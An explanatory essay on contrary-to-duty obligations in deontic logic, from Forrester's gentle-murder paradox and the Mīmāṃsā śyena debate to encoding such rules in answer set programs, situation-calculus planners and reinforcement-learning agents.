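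On this reading, the Hansson–Lewis ranking is too permissive, because it allows a rule for a bad context to conflict with other rules still in force. In Prakken and Sergot's example, a considerate assassin is subject to three rules: do not kill, do not offer anyone a cigarette, and if you kill, offer the victim a cigarette first. A Hansson–Lewis model can make all three true if the best worlds contain no killing and no cigarettes, and the best worlds with a killing contain a cigarette. But the assassin could kill without offering a cigarette, and the killing gives no reason for the ban on cigarettes to lapse. Prakken and Sergot think that, on a natural reading, the rules are inconsistent, because the best of the bad worlds should resemble the ideal ones as closely as possible.

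They first looked for a general principle that would carry unrelated duties over into bad contexts, then proved that no such principle can work in a Hansson–Lewis logic. Suppose you ought to pay your taxes and ought to visit your neighbour, and consider the context in which you do exactly one of the two. You could still meet either duty on its own, so the proposed principle carries both over. You then have a duty to do both, which is impossible in a context where you do only one.

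A third case suggested a different approach. Cottage rules that ban dogs but require any dog to be a poodle are consistent, and they have the same structure as Smith's. If the owners add "no poodles", the rules seem to conflict, even though the ban on dogs already implied this. Prakken and Sergot conclude that only explicitly stated rules should determine the ranking of worlds. One world ranks above another if its violations are a proper subset of the other's, and rules for wider contexts take priority over rules for narrower ones. The closure rule still applies to the resulting duties, so a ban on dogs still implies a ban on poodles.

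The two-phase logic yields a similar result for Smith. If the legislature explicitly enacts "do not murder gently", this is a phase-one duty that carries over to the context of murder, where it conflicts with the rule about gentleness. The agreement between two quite different constructions is some evidence that the paradox depends on which rules a legislator states as well as on what those rules imply.

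### Actual and ideal obligations

In a series of papers from 1997 to 2022, José Carmo and Andrew Jones offered another way to give Smith an unconditional instruction. They distinguish what is fixed given the agents' decisions from what would be fixed whatever they decided. Suppose Smith has decided to murder his victim but has not decided how. The murder is fixed in the first sense, so he has an *actual* obligation to do it gently. He could still decide otherwise, so he also has an *ideal* obligation not to murder. The logic uses a different operator for each kind of obligation, so the two do not contradict each other. The rule for detaching an actual obligation also requires that the agent can still either comply or fail to comply. Smith's decision has already fixed the murder, so the rule gives him no actual obligation to commit it.

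The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which obligation should guide Smith. If it is the actual one, he has replaced a duty not to murder with a duty to murder gently just by deciding to murder, and people should not be able to escape their duties so easily.

Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a different fault, in the axioms for conditional obligation. The example concerns exam grades, but Smith's options show the result more starkly. Let them be, from best to worst, leaving Jones alone, wounding him, murdering him gently and murdering him violently. Assume that between the first two he ought to leave Jones alone, and that between the last two he ought to murder gently. In Carmo and Jones's 2022 system, the following steps are valid:

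1. Given either pair of options, Smith ought to "leave Jones alone or murder him gently", since within each pair this picks out the required option.
2. The same duty therefore holds given all four options.
3. It still holds if leaving Jones alone is no longer an option, because he can meet it by murdering gently.
4. Given that he will wound or murder Jones, Smith ought to murder him gently.

Wounding Jones would have been better. The derivation first weakens a duty by adding an alternative and then narrows the condition. Van der Torre and Tan prohibit this order.

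Kjos-Hanssen also classified all the finite models of the strongest version of the 1997 system, with a proof checked by computer. Apart from models with no obligations and models that forbid nothing, each model forbids exactly one world. Such a system cannot express the ban on murder if gentle and violent murders happen in different worlds, because the ban has to exclude both worlds.

### The śyena controversy

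Philosophers in India discussed a similar problem for more than two thousand years. The Vedas, the sacred texts of Hinduism, prescribe that anyone who desires to kill an enemy perform the śyena, a one-day ritual supposed to cause the enemy's death. They also forbid harming any living being. The Mīmāṃsā school, which developed principles for interpreting Vedic commands, held that the Vedas could not contradict themselves. Its main authors agreed that nobody should perform the śyena but disagreed about why. Van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues formalised three of their answers in a paper in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (eds. Liu, Marra and colleagues, 2021).

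Prabhākara, in about the seventh century, took the prescription to be a real obligation, conditional on the desire to kill. He understood this desire as an irreversible decision that already counts as violence, so the obligation is contrary-to-duty. The logic that van Berkel and colleagues use to formalize his view includes the closure rule for obligations, so it implies a duty to harm, given the desire to kill. This duty is consistent with the general ban on harm because the two have different conditions, just as O(k | k) is consistent with O(not-k | ⊤). The drawback is also similar, since the logic cannot apply the general ban to people who desire to kill.

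Kumārila, writing at around the same time, denied that the prescription creates any duty. He held that rituals for a particular result are reliable methods for people who want that result, and that anyone can omit them without doing wrong. Someone who wants an enemy dead but harms nobody therefore breaks no rule. This removes the conflict, but it would not suit Forrester's legislature, because if the rule about gentleness is only advice, a violent murderer breaks no more rules than a gentle one.

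Maṇḍana, in about the eighth century, reduced all commands to statements about the results of actions. On his account, an obligatory act reduces bad karma and a forbidden one increases it. The śyena sacrifice brings about an enemy's death and, because it causes harm, also increases bad karma. Both statements can be true, so the texts are consistent, and the conflict is between the sacrificer's desire for the enemy's death and his desire to be free of bad karma. Maṇḍana held that bad karma incomparably outweighs any benefit the ritual could bring, so no rational person would perform it.

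## Writing such rules for machines

The Mīmāṃsā authors could argue about what a difficult command meant, but a conventional program applies its rules exactly as written, so the programmer has to decide in advance what happens after a violation. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande give the example of a household robot that must not touch a valuable vase but must be gentle if it has to move it. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds the same kind of rule, a contrary-to-duty obligation, in the Act's Article 20, which applies when a high-risk AI system does not meet the legal requirements.

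A program that encodes Forrester's rules must forbid murder. If Smith murders Jones anyway, the program must record a violation and still require the murder to be gentle. The three most obvious encodings all fail to do this.

### Three encodings that fail

The first treats the ban as a hard constraint, a condition that every state the program considers must satisfy. This excludes every state with a murder in it, so the rule about gentleness never applies. That is harmless if the machine can always comply, but sometimes it can't. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) tested rules on versions of the video game Pac-Man, including one that forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts. Two vulnerable ghosts can corner him so that he has to eat one. A hard constraint would then exclude every move, and the program would have no answer.

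The second encoding uses two unconditional duties, O(not-k) and O g, which are inconsistent in SDL. Even without the no-conflict principle, the rest of SDL combines them into a single duty, O(not-k and g). Since nobody can murder gently without murdering, "not-k and g" is a contradiction and entails every sentence. The closure rule therefore makes everything obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion. A robot with the corresponding rules about the vase would have a duty both to smash it and to leave it alone.

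The third encoding makes gentleness an exception, so that murder is forbidden unless it is gentle. This is consistent, but a gentle murderer has now done nothing wrong. The table applies the same mistake to Prakken and Sergot's cottage rules, which ban fences except by the sea and require any fence to be white. It assumes that breaking either the ban or the colour rule carries a fine:

| Cottage | Fines under the rules | Fines if whiteness is an exception |
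|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | none | none |
| Inland, white fence | one, for the fence | none |
| Inland, red fence | two, for the fence and its colour | one, for the fence |
| By the sea, white fence | none | none |
| By the sea, red fence | none | none |

The last row follows Hatschka and colleagues, who interpret the colour rule as applying only where the fence itself is a violation. Read literally, the rule would also cover seaside fences.

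Besides cancelling fines, the mistaken encoding would make a machine that planned by the rules put up a white fence wherever one was useful. It would also remove the reason to take down an existing fence. Gabbay and Straßer (2012), in *Reactive Standard Deontic Logic*, point out that a fence can be taken down, whereas a murder cannot be undone. Removing an illegal fence is better than painting it, but only the original ban gives the owner a reason to remove it.

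### Ranking what Smith can do

A program can keep both rules if it ranks actions, much as Hansson and Lewis ranked worlds. Claßen and Delgrande did this in 2020 using the situation calculus, a logic for planning in which each situation is a history of actions. With k and g now standing for the actions of murdering and murdering gently, their two rules are:

- any action ⇒ not-k
- k ⇒ g

The arrow means that an agent committed to what is on the left ought to do what is on the right. The programmer does not have to supply the ranks, because a procedure works them out from the rules:

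1. Start with both rules. Only actions other than murder satisfy them both, so these actions get rank 0.
2. Keep only the rules whose left side is incompatible with satisfying the whole set. Nobody can murder Jones and satisfy both rules, so the rule about gentleness stays and the ban drops out. A gentle murder satisfies the remaining rule and gets rank 1.
3. Repeat the test. Smith can murder Jones and satisfy the rule about gentleness, so this rule drops out too. With no rules left, a violent murder gets rank 2.

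The ranks then become an ordinary axiom of the planning theory:

| Action a | bad(a) |
|---|---|
| anything except murdering Jones | 0 |
| murdering Jones gently | 1 |
| murdering Jones, but not gently | 2 |

A planner adds up these numbers over each whole course of action and looks for the lowest total. A murder therefore counts against every situation that follows, and later good behaviour cannot undo this.

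Adding the ranks is questionable, however, because they give only an order. If the same rules protected a second person, two gentle murders would score 2, the same as one violent murder, although nothing in the rules implies that they are equally bad.

The procedure also has trouble with exceptions. In another of Claßen and Delgrande's examples, people ought not to eat with their hands, but ought to eat pizza that way. The second rule is meant as an exception, yet eating pizza by hand gets rank 1, just like a gentle murder, so under this ranking the diner does best to avoid pizza altogether. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this consequence and trace it to their ranking method, which logicians developed for reasoning about what is normal. Here an exception counts as a violation, which is the reverse of the mistake about the white fence.

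Hatschka and colleagues treat the two differently. They use answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what a solution must be like and a solver finds the solutions, called answer sets. An ordinary constraint eliminates answer sets. A weak constraint, written `:~`, only attaches a cost to them, and the solver returns those with the lowest cost. Hatschka and colleagues work through the fence instead of the murder, but their general pattern for contrary-to-duty rules gives the following program for Smith:

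```
:~ -F(k). [1:2]
:~ Do(k), -O(g). [1:2]
Do(k) :- Do(g).
```

Here F means forbidden, O means obligatory, Do means that Smith performs the act, and the minus sign is negation. The first line imposes a penalty if murder is not forbidden. The second imposes a penalty if Smith murders Jones and gentleness is not obligatory. Under the third, anyone who murders gently also murders. The label `[1:2]` sets the penalty at 1 and the priority level at 2. The solver minimises penalties at higher levels first.

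Every program of this kind also includes a common set of rules. They eliminate answer sets in which someone performs a forbidden act or omits an obligatory one, and at level 1 they discourage duties and prohibitions that nothing requires. The best answer sets for each of Smith's choices are then:

| Smith's choice | Duties and prohibitions | Cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No murder | murder forbidden | 0 |
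| Gentle murder | gentleness obligatory | 1 |
| Violent murder | none | 2 |

These answer sets are in the right order, and none of them contains a duty to murder. The pattern for exceptions adds a condition that switches off the weak constraint, so exceptions incur no penalty. A fence by the sea therefore has a penalty of 0 at level 2, and a white fence inland has a penalty of 1.

The middle column shows the weakness. An answer set cannot contain both an act and a ban on it, so when Smith murders Jones, the ban on murder is missing from the answer set. If the murder is violent, the duty to be gentle is missing too. The violations are recorded only as penalties, so anyone who wants to know which rules Smith broke has to work it out from the total penalty.

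### Rules that lapse when broken

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, also use answer set programming, but they encode obligations as ordinary constraints. With k and g in place of their longer names, their program for Forrester's paradox is:

```
k :- not -k, not k.
:- k, not g.
k :- g.
```

The program uses two kinds of negation. `-k` means that Smith definitely does not murder Jones, while `not k` means only that the program cannot prove that he does. If the program could prove neither k nor `-k`, the first line would make k true because k was unproven. That is a contradiction, so the solver rejects that case. So Smith does not murder Jones unless something else in the program establishes that he does. The second line rejects every answer set with a murder that is not gentle. It translates both O(k → g) and k → O g, the two readings of Forrester's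 rule that SDL distinguishes.

Gupta and colleagues observe that under this program Smith cannot kill without killing gently, and they count the paradox as resolved. But people can break the second rule as well as the first. Suppose an investigator adds two facts, that Smith murdered Jones (`k`) and that he did not do it gently (`-g`). The second line rules out every candidate, so the program has no answer sets and can neither record the breach nor imply anything about what should happen next. The hard constraint failed in the same way, but here the failure affects only violent murders.

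If the investigator enters only the murder and lets the solver try both values of g, the result is arguably worse. The solver rejects the violent case and returns an answer set in which the murder was gentle, so the program reports as fact what was only a duty.

The first rule has a different problem. Gupta and colleagues hold that when someone violates an obligation, the program should drop the constraint that represents it. They encode exceptions in the same way. In their table manners example, a ban on eating with one's fingers lapses when the host serves asparagus, and the line for this ban has the same form as the line about murder. The program therefore cannot distinguish violating a ban, as the gentle murderer does, from being exempt from it, as the guest eating asparagus is, because the ban lapses in both cases.

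The program could represent a violent murder if the programmer replaced the second line with `brutal :- k, not g.`, which adds the label `brutal` to the answer set instead of eliminating the set. A weak constraint could then attach a penalty to the label.

Gupta and colleagues use such labels in a longer example about a borrowed car, which the borrower must return by noon. In one test, the borrower falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the afternoon, and the program reports a failure to return it by noon. But the program can derive this label only from causes the programmer has listed, such as illness. If the borrower is late out of carelessness, the program has no answer sets, as with the violent murder.

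Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, also let the ban lapse, but in a system that can keep it when necessary. They treat obligations as defaults, rules of inference that apply unless something blocks them. For Forrester's case they use two:

- Infer that not-k is obligatory, provided that the resulting duties are consistent with the facts.
- From the fact that k, infer that g is obligatory, with the same proviso.

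Without any facts, the logic implies the ban on murder. Given that Smith murders Jones, it implies the duty to be gentle instead. No valid derivation contains both, so there is no contradiction. But after the murder, the logic no longer implies that Smith ought not to have murdered Jones, even though he broke that duty.

This matters in another of Piazza and Sabatini's examples, where drivers ought not to double-park, and a driver who double-parks when he ought not to must pay a fine. To derive the fine, they state the ban without the proviso, so that it still applies when a driver breaks it. With the proviso, double-parking would cancel the ban, and the driver would owe nothing.

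Their version of the cottage rules suggests a better encoding for Forrester's paradox as well. The ban on fences lists owning a dog as an explicit exception, in which case a fence is required. The ban has no general proviso about consistency with the facts, so if there is a fence but no dog, it still holds, and the duty to have a white fence also follows. Only a derivation that combines the two fails. The fence therefore still counts as a violation, unlike a fence required because of a dog.

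However, this example brings back part of Forrester's problem. The logic represents "there is a white fence" as "there is a fence and it is white", so the existence of an illegal fence yields a duty to have a fence. The murder example avoids this only because Piazza and Sabatini represent killing and killing gently by two unrelated letters, which leaves out the entailment that caused the paradox.

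### Penalties and learning agents

Many machines learn their behaviour instead of deriving it from rules. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial which actions earn the most reward, so the obvious way to teach it a rule is to deduct points for violations. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for a murder and 3 more for brutality. Refraining from murder then scores 0, a gentle murder −10 and a violent murder −13. These scores rank the three options correctly, penalise every violation, and still give the agent a reason to be gentle if it murders.

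But the agent adds these penalties to everything else it gains or loses. If murdering Jones is worth 12 points, a gentle murder scores 2 and beats doing nothing. Any gain above 10 points has the same result, and a violent murder scores higher still if the violence adds more than 3 points. The average penalty for a risk is much smaller, at only 0.1 points for an action with a 1 per cent chance of killing Jones gently.

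If the penalty for murder is finite, a large enough gain can still outweigh it. An infinite penalty would outweigh any gain, but a gentle murder and a violent one would then both score minus infinity, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the gentle one. Maṇḍana's view that bad karma *incomparably* outweighs any benefit suggests another approach. The agent can compare its options first by murder, then by brutality, and consider its other gains only when these are equal. No gain can then outweigh a murder, and the agent still prefers a gentle murder to a violent one. The levels of weak constraints work this way. However, even a minor rule placed above the agent's other goals outweighs all of them. A robot with such a rule about the vase would not move it to reach an injured person, unless a higher rule required the rescue.

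The same difficulties arise in research on learning agents. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) lists contrary-to-duty obligations among the limitations of its method and suggests penalties graded by how much of a set of rules the agent violates. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan train agents to minimise penalties for violations, and their case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations.

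The same researchers, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, revised the method a year later in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025). They explain that in the earlier version, programmers had to find the size of each penalty by trial and error, which made it hard to enforce rules of different rank. Changing a rule also meant training the agent again. In the new version, they make each rule a separate objective so that they can rank the rules.

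The Pac-Man experiments include a rule for what to do after a violation. In one version, Hatschka and colleagues forbid Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, forbid him to eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and require him to stop for one move after eating either. The duty to stop is contrary-to-duty whenever the meal was a violation, though not when he eats the orange ghost after an earlier one. They trained the agent on 250 games and then ran 1,000 more, with an answer set program filtering its moves:

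| | All ghosts forbidden | Version with the duty to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| Average score | 1,217 | 1,204 |
| Blue ghosts eaten per game | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.018 | 0.043 |

We can learn little about the duty to stop from these results, because Pac-Man ate only about 45 ghosts in the 1,000 games and the figures do not include how often he stopped afterwards. The lower rate of wins accounts for about half of the 13-point difference in average score, since the game deducts 500 points for a loss. Hatschka and colleagues attribute the difference to the stops, because the game also deducts points as time passes, but each of 45 stops would have to lower the score by almost 300 points to produce it.

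An agent that has learned to obey the first rule will seldom need the second, so ordinary play rarely tests the second rule well. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which describes a more direct test, illustrates contrary-to-duty obligations with an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to make sure that an order goes out next. For the test, the researchers gave a high reward for reaching a checkpoint and forced the agent to move north, which put it in the situation that the secondary obligation covers. They then checked whether, from there, the agent had an obligation to reach the checkpoint next with a probability of at least 0.7.
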